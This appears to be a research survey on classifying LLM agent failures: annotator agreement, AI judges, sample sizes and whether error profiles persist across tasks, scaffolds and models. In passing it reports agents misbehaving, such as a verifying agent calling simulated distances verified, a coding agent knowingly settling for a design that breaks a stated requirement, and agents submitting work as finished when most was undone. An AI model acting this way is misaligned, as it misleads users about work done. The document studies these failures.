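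AgentRx's categories are especially poorly suited to omissions. Its category for departures from instructions or a plan includes both skipping steps and adding unplanned ones, so the two errors can get the same label. Leaving out relevant information counts as "invention". None of the labels in the table indicates how confident the agent was, so they don't show whether a guess was overconfident.

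### How far readers agree

Two people who label at random will agree some of the time. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they reached with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and a version called Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers.

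Agreement between reviewers can look much weaker after correcting for chance. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 proposed diagrams of how faults had spread through a computer system, and they agreed on 97.4%. But each accepted about 97% of the diagrams, so they would have agreed on 93.6% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or about 0.59. When they reviewed labels for how agents had failed, they agreed on 97.2%, but kappa was only 0.53.

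Reported agreement between annotators on the kind of failure is often high. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, and Barke and colleagues report 0.89 for their nine categories. But the MAST annotators reached 0.88 after three rounds of discussion, and Barke and colleagues measured agreement on 30 runs from the same three sources that had shaped their categories. Discussion can raise agreement substantially. When two annotators working with Shah and colleagues sorted software projects by whether they were agent software, their kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they settled their disagreements and tightened the criteria. Colleagues can therefore learn to agree, which is useful if the same people will label every agent, but is weaker evidence that a stranger using the written definitions would produce the same profile.

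*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) comes closer to testing whether someone can identify an error from a written definition alone. Two native speakers, working separately from a short definition, judged why a model had failed and agreed with a kappa of 0.659. Kappas were higher, from 0.854 to 0.932, for judgments about whether the model had produced the right number.

Finding the step responsible for a failure is a separate problem, and often a harder one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced engineers read 289 runs and mark every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The engineers disagreed partly because experts have different ideas of a good run. One may think the agents should have searched the web first,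 while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code.

Agreement looks better when annotators must identify a single source of the failure, partly because of how researchers handle disagreements. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the final labels are unanimous because the three annotators discussed the runs until they all agreed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step on one set of runs, but the researchers had kept only runs on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. Even on those runs, agreement on the category of the error was only "fair", which usually means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40.

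Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 minutes or more per run, so most large profiles rely on AI judges. Cemri and colleagues' judge matched the experts on 94% of labels (kappa 0.77) when its prompt included worked examples, and on 89% (kappa 0.58) when it didn't. Accuracy fell much less than kappa, probably because any one failure mode is absent from most runs, so a judge that answers "absent" is usually right. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and a model that named failures described in research papers and on GitHub.

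Judges agree most about events they can observe directly. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 93 to 97% of labels for whether a team member had shared information late, never shared it or had it ignored. They agreed 80% of the time on whether the team had reasoned wrongly from the evidence, but chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, so the kappa was 0.17.

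Agreement between judges on the exact step of an error varies widely. In *ReCast* (2026), three judges from different companies all chose the same step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, or about half. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), all four judges chose the same step in 3 of 57 runs, although at least two of them came within one step of each other in 56. Those judges fell into two families, one that tended to choose early steps and one that tended to choose late ones, so agreement between two judges from the same family would have overstated their reliability.

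The automated diagnosis that Barke and colleagues built on GPT-5 shows how accuracy depends on the length of the run. These are its best results against the human labels:

| Task | Median steps per run | Right step | Right category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Runs from earlier datasets | 10 | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Retail service | 36 | 42.7% | 47.0% |

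A random guess among three steps would be right about a third of the time, so the result in the top row is less impressive than it looks.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, avoided relying on human opinion by planting the errors themselves. They took successful runs, inserted one of ten kinds of error into each, and kept the 303 runs in which the error caused a failure. An ordinary AI judge identified the right kind of error in about 18 to 21% of these runs and the right step in 2 to 4%. Their own tool, AgentScope, which checks for each kind of error separately before deciding which one caused the failure, identified the right kind in 42 to 46% and the right step in 28 to 35%. Most of these tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are now old, and newer judges are at least more consistent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-6 judges gave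 the same answer three times in a row on most runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on fewer than half.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report 92% accuracy for ErrorAtlas labels, but they measured it with a test much easier than assigning a label. They gave a judge model each error with its assigned label and one other label drawn at random, and the model picked the better fit. Random guessing would score 50%, and many of the random alternatives are easy to reject, such as a "unit conversion error" label for a mistake in an essay.

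### Ninety-five failures read again

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 95 multi-agent failures that other researchers had labeled. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs in which people had identified the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, where it became visible and what happened in between. No person checked a sample of these records, so the counts below are only as reliable as Claude's judgment.

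Claude placed the origin of the error at the same step as the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually a plan or fact sheet that contained the wrong assumption before any agent acted on it.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed, such as the delivery date on the old kettle. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

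This complicates a forecast that multiplies each kind of error by its own factor. If most failures require both an error and a missed chance to catch it, a change that makes the evidence harder to miss could reduce failures of every kind. A refund tool that rejects orders more than a year old would have prevented the failure in the kettle run whether the agent's error was a misreading, an omission or a guess.

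Wang and colleagues also compared symptoms with origins. Claude assigned MAST's "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. Of these failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. If patchier records tripled the failures that begin with fabrication and didn't affect the rest, the 44 failures would become 76, about 1.7 times as many. The number would triple for an agent whose incorrect verifications all began with fabrications and stay the same for one that never fabricated, so a forecaster can't predict the increase from the symptom label alone.

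Their most surprising result came from a text search that needed no judgment. Who&When includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer and other specialists. In 26 of these (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of the 26, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the web surfer, for 21 of those 25.

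Wang and colleagues write that neither symptom taxonomies nor labels for the responsible agent represent such a failure. This is true of MAST and Who&When, but AgentRx has a category for blocked runs. Barke and colleagues sampled 44 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and put 9 of them in this category. Since they left out only 14 runs, at least 12 of the 44 must have crashed, so at least three crashed runs got some other label.

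In one run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, long before the filter blocked it at step 51. The human annotators labeled the run "invention of new information", while the automated judge picked the block as the error.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the filter caused these failures, most of them should disappear when the owner changes provider or makes the scaffold recover from a rejected request. They should also recur with other agents that send the same requests. If the agents had already gone wrong before the crash, removing the crash would only replace an invented answer with a wrong one. The crash explains at most 45% of the failures in that set, and finding the exact share would require running the agents again. A profile built on the original labels doesn't show that the filter may be responsible, so a developer who trusted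 it might spend a month improving the web surfer even if the filter was the cause.

### Whether the labels have to be true

The categories may mostly reflect what their creators were studying. Researchers studying teams of agents wrote MAST, so nearly half its failure modes concern relations between agents. As *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several of those modes can occur only when agents communicate, so an error profile can change because the scaffold changed how much they communicate.

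*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that keep information private from each other, needed categories that MAST lacks and did not need three of MAST's own. Barke and colleagues diagnosed 1,022 runs from the MAST collection, and 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. Wang and colleagues wrote a new scheme with these precedents in mind, but it needed immediate changes because the vocabulary of the first version did not fit at 14 points when they tried it on 20 runs.

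This objection describes the labels correctly, but a forecast may not need the true cause of a failure. If an agent's runs often end with a required field empty, and this continues next month, a count of empty fields can help predict next month's failures even if nobody learns why the fields are empty. The forecaster does need each label to mean the same thing every time, for every agent being compared.

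*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* notes that two raters can disagree about which failures carry a label and still give each model a similar rate, so an error profile can be repeatable even when the individual labels are not. Suppose two raters each call 40 of 100 failures omissions but have only 25 of those in common. They agree on 70 of the 100, for a kappa of about 0.38, yet both profiles show an omission rate of 40%.

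Random labeling mistakes make agents look more alike than they are. In the earlier calculation, agent A had 14 omissions and 3 guesses, and agent B had 3 omissions and 14 guesses. If a reader swaps one label in five at random, the reader will count, on average, about 11.8 omissions for A and 5.2 for B, so the gap in omissions shrinks from 11 to 6.6. The agreement between two such readers would have a kappa of 0.36.

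If two kinds of error are equally common and judges mislabel them independently and at random, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the square root of kappa. By this rough estimate, the judges used by Rahman and colleagues would preserve about 81% of a difference between broad families, where kappa was 0.66, and 55% between fine categories, where it was 0.30. Broad families therefore look good enough for a forecast, but fine categories would need many more runs to show the same difference.

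Larger samples don't correct labeling errors that are biased in one direction, because the bias recurs in every new batch. In Wang and colleagues' labels, fabrication is the origin of 7% of the Magentic-One failures and 39% of the failures by automatically assembled teams. Random mislabeling is unlikely to have produced a gap that wide, but a judge could have widened it if it detected fabrication more reliably in the second group's much shorter runs.

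Repeatable labels are also not enough when conditions change. As with the skipped valve check, the same omission can have different causes, so a count of empty fields is little help in predicting how a new form will affect errors. To predict that, the label has to track whatever the change affects, but it needn't give a complete causal account. For example, knowing that the failures happen only to customers with more than ten orders would be enough to predict trouble with longer order histories, even without knowing about the scaffold.

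An automated judge can miss the kind of error that such a forecast is about. In the retail-service runs that Barke and colleagues labeled by hand, the most common category, at 33.3%, was a user request with too little information. In two of its settings, their automated judge was right about none of those runs. A shop that used the judge in either setting to find out which agent handles incomplete requests worst would have no failures of that kind to count.

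## Whether an agent keeps the same pattern of errors

Even a perfectly labeled error profile can predict later failures only if the agent keeps making roughly the same mix of mistakes when the run, the tasks, the scaffold or the model changes. The mix may stay much the same after one of these changes but not another. It may also appear to have changed when it hasn't, because most profiles are based on very few failures.

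### How many failures a profile needs

Suppose someone reads 20 of an agent's failures and finds 14 omissions, a share of 70%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of failures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 14 omissions in 20 failures, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so omissions could make up slightly under half of this agent's failures or a large majority of them.

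More failures narrow the range, but a better agent needs more runs to produce them.

| Failures read | Omissions | 95% interval | Runs needed at 80% accuracy | Runs needed at 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

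With only five failures, four of them omissions, the interval is 38% to 96%, which is close to useless.

Choosing between two agents takes a comparison of two uncertain shares, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many failures from each agent:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Agents A and B from the earlier calculation had omission shares of 70% and 15%. About 9 failures from each would be enough to tell them apart, or a few more in practice because the formula is rough for small samples. Real agents are unlikely to differ so much. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 90 failures from each agent, and telling 70% from 60% takes about 350. An agent with 95% accuracy needs about 1,800 runs to produce 90 failures. Labeling mistakes increase the number of failures needed. If a reader swaps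 one label in five, as in the earlier example, telling 70% from 50% takes about 265 failures from each agent instead of 90.

All of this assumes that the failures are independent. They usually aren't when an agent attempts the same tasks again and again.

### Running the same tasks again

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They gave three models 150 tasks that each required correctly formatted calls to software tools, and ran every task ten times at the least random setting. Depending on the model, only 1, 3 or 4 of the 150 tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Each task was a single request, though, and a long agent run leaves more room for small differences to build up.

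Extra runs are less informative when results are this stable. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed more than 420 times, and in 130 of those failures (about 30%) it produced a malformed call that the software couldn't read. If the failures were independent, the interval for that share would be 26% to 35%, but they came from only 43 tasks. Counting each task once, with malformed calls in about 13 of the 43, widens the interval to 19% to 45%. Running the same tasks ten times makes the estimate for those tasks more precise but adds little information about how often the model would make this error on new ones.

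Chen and colleagues also tried four rewordings that kept the request the same, for example by adding a generic line about using the tools. Accuracy hardly changed, but some of the tasks that failed were different. They report that wording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but those ratios compare differences on single tasks with differences in average scores over all 150 tasks. In a like-for-like comparison, any two wordings disagreed on at most 4.4% of matched results, compared with roughly 1% or less for plain reruns. They sorted failures by kind only under the original wording, so their results don't show whether rewording changes the kind of failure.

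Agents' working habits are also steady from run to run. Badertdinov and Golubev analyzed 143,209 trajectories from 125 coding agents and measured six features of how each agent worked, such as how many actions it took, how much of its effort went into exploring the code and how often it ran tests. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on shared tasks. All 60 pairs differed reliably on at least two of the six features, and 58 differed on at least three. As a control, they split each agent's own repeated runs into halves, which differed on at least three features in only 0.8% of the splits.

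These are habits, not errors. An agent that rarely runs tests may let more bugs through, or it may write code that needs less testing. But the control does show that equally accurate agents differ in repeatable ways, and an error profile would be useful only if it were repeatable too.

### New tasks

In the same study, Badertdinov and Golubev tested whether an agent's habits carry over to unfamiliar code. They split 413 code repositories into two halves and built two profiles of each of 111 agents, one from each half. The profiles left out success, token counts and tool names, which might have revealed which agent it was. The closest match to a profile in the other half belonged to the same agent 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

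However, the agents hadn't all attempted the same mix of tasks, so some of the resemblance may come from the tasks. For instance, if one agent had received mostly tasks from recent months in both halves, that could have made its two profiles look alike.

A smaller comparison in the study largely avoids the problem. Sixteen agents each attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages, and the researchers measured each agent's habits relative to the average on each task. Using profiles from some of the languages, they could identify the agent in the others 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy was 56.3% for the worst split of the languages. This is good evidence that an agent has a recognizable way of working in code. It is weaker evidence that an agent keeps the same pattern of errors, since an agent could test its work consistently in every language and still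 start misreading requests when the requests change.

Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Agentic Performance at the Edge*. They tested small models that could run on local hardware, drawn from three families. The agents had to diagnose unexpected cloud-computing costs (25 tasks) or faults in computer systems (35 tasks), with the same tools and a limit of 12 steps. The table gives accuracy and the main kinds of failure, as shares of each family's failures.

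| Model family | Domain | Accuracy | Wrong answer | Tool error and out of steps | Tool error only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Costs | 49.7% | 90.9% | Under 3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | System faults | 5.9% | 89.3% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Phi | Costs | 35.5% | 43.0% | 47.9% | 5.8% |
| Phi | System faults | 1.3% | 30.1% | 64.9% | 3.3% |
| Mistral | Costs | 33.3% | 58.2% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral | System faults | 2.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% | 8.8% |

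Qwen's mix of errors hardly changed, although its accuracy fell sharply. In the other two model families, the mix shifted, mostly toward runs that hit a tool error and then ran out of steps.

Each profile in the table can be matched to the closest one in the other domain by adding up the differences between their shares. This finds the right family in four of six cases, compared with two on average for random guessing. Qwen matches itself both times, but Phi's cost profile is closer to Mistral's system-fault profile than to Phi's own.

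That is modest support for persistence, but the shares pool all the models in a family, so they can hide differences between individual agents. "Wrong answer" is also such a broad label that Qwen could have made quite different mistakes in the two domains and still had a 90% share in both.

### New scaffolds

A change of scaffold can alter an agent's error profile without altering its failure rate. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran five models on tasks such as issuing a refund, where an agent has to establish certain facts before it acts. Each model worked in a scaffold associated with its own family and in a shared one called Inspect. On the tasks that called for exactly one action, the model GLM-5.2 produced these results:

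| Share of all attempts | ZCode scaffold | Inspect scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acted before establishing the facts | 66% | 29% |
| Never acted | 1% | 37% |
| All failures | 68% | 69% |

A shop that had profiled GLM-5.2's errors in ZCode would have prepared for unjustified refunds. After a switch to Inspect, more than half of the agent's errors would have been failures to issue a refund, which a check on outgoing refunds would not have caught.

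For every model of the five except GLM-5.2, acting too early remained the main failure on these tasks in both scaffolds. The earlier test in which failure shares barely moved across three scaffolds also suggests that error patterns persist. So an agent's error profile often stays the same in a new scaffold, but a buyer can't assume that it will.

The scaffold can change which tasks an agent fails even when the profile and accuracy look similar. Qwen3.8's overall success rate on 570 tasks differed by only 2.8 percentage points between the two scaffolds. But when Lin and colleagues took the majority result of three runs in each scaffold, the outcomes differed on 134 tasks, or 23.5%. Some of that difference would also appear between two sets of runs in the same scaffold.

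Some scaffolds' instructions cause a particular kind of failure. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) compared light instructions with longer, more procedural ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed once with the light version and ten times with a moderately procedural one, each time by breaking the required output format. Across that model and Qwen3.5-122B, 25 of the 26 failures under the two more procedural versions were format violations. The models seem to have understood the tasks but added explanations where the format didn't allow any. An error profile based on those runs would mostly reflect the effects of the instructions.

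A scaffold can also make one kind of failure less common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, on matched tasks, agents timed out 42% of the time in a basic scaffold limited to typed commands and 26% of the time in scaffolds with more built-in tools. When one kind of failure becomes less common, every other kind makes up a larger share of the total, even if the agent makes those other mistakes as often as before.

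Shares of failures are awkward for forecasting because one type's share can rise simply because another's falls. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), extra scaffolding around a small model cut mismatched tool parameters from 17.8% to 9.5% of failures, while reasoning and planning errors rose from 26.4% to 34.2%. According to the paper, the bad tool calls had been hiding weak reasoning, which appeared once the scaffold corrected the calls and runs got further. A forecaster can avoid the arithmetic problem by counting each type of failure per 100 runs, but runs that stopped at a bad tool call still provide little evidence about what the agent would have done next.

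### Successor models

A new model may share much of its predecessor's training, so it may make some of the same mistakes. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, found that models of different sizes had very similar patterns of errors. They collected wrong answers to mathematics questions from small and large models in the Qwen and Llama families, had an AI model label the failures, and ranked the kinds of failure by how common they were. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

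| Large model | One small model, same family | Three small models combined, same family | Three small models combined, other family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

All the models answered questions from the same two collections, so the questions alone can't explain why models resembled their own family so much more. Wu and colleagues suggest that models in a family share weaknesses because they share architecture and training data, though they didn't test this. Their labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 100.

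But the study used written answers to mathematics questions, so the models could not misuse tools or forget steps from a long list. It also compared model sizes rather than successive releases. A small and a large Qwen2.5 model share much more of their training than two generations of a product may.

Comparisons across model generations give less evidence of a stable pattern. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) studied agents on long security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point and often failed afterward. A developer who had built a fix for Gemini 2.5's early failures would have been helping Gemini 3.7 with a step it could usually do already.

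Habits can also change abruptly. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that reads a chosen range of lines for 6.9% of its file reads. Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%, and the rate stayed near that level through Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both averaged about 24 actions per run at medium effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. The effort setting also affects habits. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at its lowest setting and 66.8% at its highest.

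As models improve, some kinds of failure disappear and others make up more of what is left. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found 16 groups of similar wrong answers for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, as the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%. Some weaknesses persisted across versions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compared newer models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on users' requests and found that the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Two types of failure made up a larger share of the hidden failures, meaning those the user gave no sign of noticing: giving the user more than they had asked for, and being unable to do what the user wanted. Neither study followed agents through long tasks, but if the same pattern holds there, an old error profile would be least reliable for predicting the kinds of error that the developer worked hardest to fix.

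### Whether a profile describes the test or the agent

Even if all these results are correct, one could object that error profiles mostly describe the tests. Any agent will guess when a test is full of incomplete requests and leave items out when a test has long checklists.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that agents keep the same pattern of errors. The study ran seven models in each of three scaffolds on the same set of command-line tasks, and people checked the labels on all 1,184 failures. "Epistemic" errors, in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information, made up 57.9% of the failures. They were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%.

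Much of that range could be sampling error, because each combination had only about 56 failures. If all 21 combinations had the same true share, sampling error alone would give the measured shares a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is about 7.5. This calculation is rough because all the agents attempted the same tasks, but it provides little clear evidence that the agents differed on this measure. They may still differ in how often they make each kind of error within the group, which includes false assumptions, neglected instructions and premature actions.

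Roig likewise found the same four patterns across model families and types of task: acting without checking, substituting a plausible item for a missing one, being misled by irrelevant data, and breaking down under a heavy load. If every agent makes these errors, knowing that a particular agent makes them doesn't help much to predict where it will fail next.

The same weakness can get a different label depending on the task. In Lin and colleagues' study, some tasks required the agent to investigate and then correctly do nothing. When Claude Opus 5 ran in its own company's scaffold, nearly all its failures on these tasks came from stopping before it had finished investigating. On the tasks that required one action, nearly all came from acting before it had finished investigating. A reader would probably call the first an omission and the second a premature action, although the agent checked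 too little in both cases.

Other tasks are broken, and the reviewers for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks for this reason. In four of them, the program that checks the answer waited for events that never occurred, so any agent would time out. An agent that attempted many such tasks would seem to have a problem with time limits.

Still, the test alone doesn't determine an agent's error profile, because several agents had clearly different profiles on the same test. On Chen and colleagues' 150 tasks, malformed calls made up 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures, 7% of Llama 3.3 70B's and under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The gap between the first and last is too wide for sampling error, even if each task counts only once. On the same cloud-cost tasks, wrong answers accounted for 90.9% of Qwen's failures and 43.0% of Phi's. The mathematics results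 support the same conclusion.

More plausibly, the test determines how often agents make each kind of error on average, and each agent departs from that average to some extent. A forecast about a particular agent should then be based on how far it departs from the average. Suppose agents on average make 50 omissions per 100 runs on one set of tasks and 30 on another. Agent X makes 60 and then 40. Its count has fallen by 20, but it is 10 above average both times, so its tendency to omit steps has persisted. Agent Y makes 50 both times, which means it has gone from average to 20 above average.

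To tell whether errors come from the agent or the test, a researcher would run every model in every scaffold on at least two sets of tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) partly does this. It runs eight pairings of model and scaffold on the same 100 research tasks and finds that the ways of failing recur across pairings. One set of tasks isn't enough because, according to *When Agents Fail* (2026), a pairing can finish more runs validly on one benchmark than its model and scaffold would separately suggest, and fewer on another.

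Both sets of tasks would need enough chances to make each kind of error, since an agent can't invent an order number if every request includes one. After reviewers removed the broken tasks, readers would label the failures without knowing which agent had produced them, and count each kind per opportunity, such as guesses per incomplete request. The researcher would subtract the average for all agents on each set, then test whether an agent's differences from the average on the first set predict its differences on the second. Splitting repeated runs in half, as Badertdinov and Golubev did, would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

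If a model shows the same departures in different scaffolds, the profile belongs to the model, and a team could reuse it after changing scaffolds. If the departures hold across tasks only for a particular pairing of model and scaffold, the team would need a new profile for each pairing. If they disappear on the second set of tasks, the first profile reflected the first set of tasks rather than the agent.

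Such a study would be possible but would take a lot of labor. Four models, three scaffolds and two sets of tasks make 24 combinations. Detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points between two combinations would take about 90 failures from each, or 2,160 trajectories in total. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed at least 20 minutes per run, so labeling them all would take at least 720 hours. AI judges could label them much faster, but the researcher would have to check that the judges were equally accurate for every agent.

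## Omissions

An omission doesn't appear in the trajectory, so to label one, a reader has to know what the task required and notice that part of it is missing. A step counts as required if the instructions or the agent's standing rules call for it, or if the requested result can't be right without it. This rule settles most cases, but not all.

In the kettle run, nobody told the agent to check the delivery date. Checking it would have prevented the error, but skipping the check is not an omission, because the agent could have refunded the right kettle without it. If skipping an unrequested check counted, nearly every failure would be an omission, since some check could almost always have caught the error.

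An agent that stops early omits all the remaining work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent assigned to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and it said it was "ready for your next instruction". Counting every missing step could produce dozens of omissions, although the agent made one bad decision. For a forecast, it is better to count that decision once and record separately how much work was left.

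Agents sometimes give a partial answer and tell the user that it is partial. This is still an omission because required content is missing, but the user knows to finish the job. A profile should therefore separate disclosed omissions from silent ones. Disclosure can also be inadequate. *Beyond Facts* (2025) reports that models often acknowledged that their answer might not fully satisfy the question, then gave a wrong answer anyway.

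If a broken tool blocks a step, an agent that tries the step and reports the problem has omitted nothing, unless it ignored another way to do the step. Failing to report the problem is also an omission. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoided blocked steps by first having a program complete every task with the tools available to the agents.

The hardest case to classify is a substitution, where the agent replaces the required behavior with something else. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that considered a design that met a stated requirement, then settled for one that didn't, partly to preserve an error that the task never asked it to keep. Classifying this as a misread instruction or a commission is more useful than calling it an omission, because a check for gaps would find nothing wrong.

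### Four causes and what they predict

An agent can omit a step because it could no longer see the requirement, thought the work was finished, ran out of time or actions, or never planned the step. Changes in the work should affect omissions differently depending on their cause.

| Cause | Longer tasks | More requirements | A completeness check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement lost from view | More omissions | More omissions | Helps if it repeats the missing requirement |
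| Work judged finished | More work left undone | Little change unless they add work | Helps if it names the unfinished items |
| Budget ran out | More omissions, mostly near the end | More omissions if each takes time | Little help without extra budget |
| Step never planned | More omissions if there are more steps to discover | Little change if the instructions state them | Helps only if its own list includes the step |

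The best evidence on lost requirements comes from simple writing tasks. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them.

The kind of error changed too. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished omitting a word from using a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". When there were few words to include, many models made both errors at similar rates. With 500, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it altered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose errors shifted away from omission. A useful forecast requires that a heavier load multiply some kinds of error much more than others. These results show that it can, but how much each kind grows has to be measured for each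 model.

The evidence also has to be recent. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 rerun by a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, found that newer models included every required word when given 500. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of them up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Beyond their limits, some models failed in new ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the full report was impractical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

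Adding requirements also makes an agent more likely to fail a run, even if it is no more likely to miss any one requirement. If it meets each requirement 99% of the time, independently, it meets all of 10 requirements 90% of the time and all of 100 only 37% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models followed single instructions well but failed more often to satisfy all of them as the number of instructions grew. A forecaster should therefore count omissions per requirement as well as per run.

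Repeating a requirement is a good way to test whether a model has lost track of it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which models met 81% of requirements at the first turn and 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by about 22 percentage points on average, so the models could evidently follow many of the requirements they had dropped.

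Agents on long jobs also lose information through compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the record of a run with a summary, often because the record has grown too long. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that behaved differently after a summary left out an earlier decision. In Liu and colleagues' business tasks, work passed its first check 84.5% of the time when the information it needed was still in the agent's context and 77.2% when compaction had removed it. After further attempts, the rates rose to 91.8% and 89.8%. Software in these tasks rejected faulty work, so the agents found out that something was wrong. Without such checks, more of the gap would probably remain.

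### Stopping too soon

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on agents that judge their work finished. They built 1,050 tasks in five sizes, with larger tasks linking more pieces of business work, such as publishing pages that depend on earlier pages. As tasks grew, the average share of the work that five models completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%.

Agents had the means to continue much of the work they left undone. In one of the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The scaffold sent a neutral request for confirmation, and the agent submitted again without doing more work. Compaction can't explain the early submission, because none had happened yet.

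The table shows how often failed final answers from two of the models came with less than a quarter of the work done and more than half of the tool allowance unused. Task size is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) exchanged with tools in the program's own solution.

| Task size, up to | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 128,000 | 15.9% | 1.6% |
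| 256,000 | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 512,000 | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| 1 million | 83.0% | 48.1% |

Neither model stopped this way on the smallest tasks, so an error profile from those tasks would have given no warning. At the next size, Gemini stopped this way about ten times as often as GPT but still completed more of the work (81.3% against 63.4%). On the largest tasks, GPT completed more, 34.1% against Gemini's 21.3%. The kind of failure had pointed to this reversal, and accuracy alone would not have. However, this is only one pair of models, picked out after the fact, and Gemini still fully finished slightly more of the largest tasks (8.1% against 1.9%).

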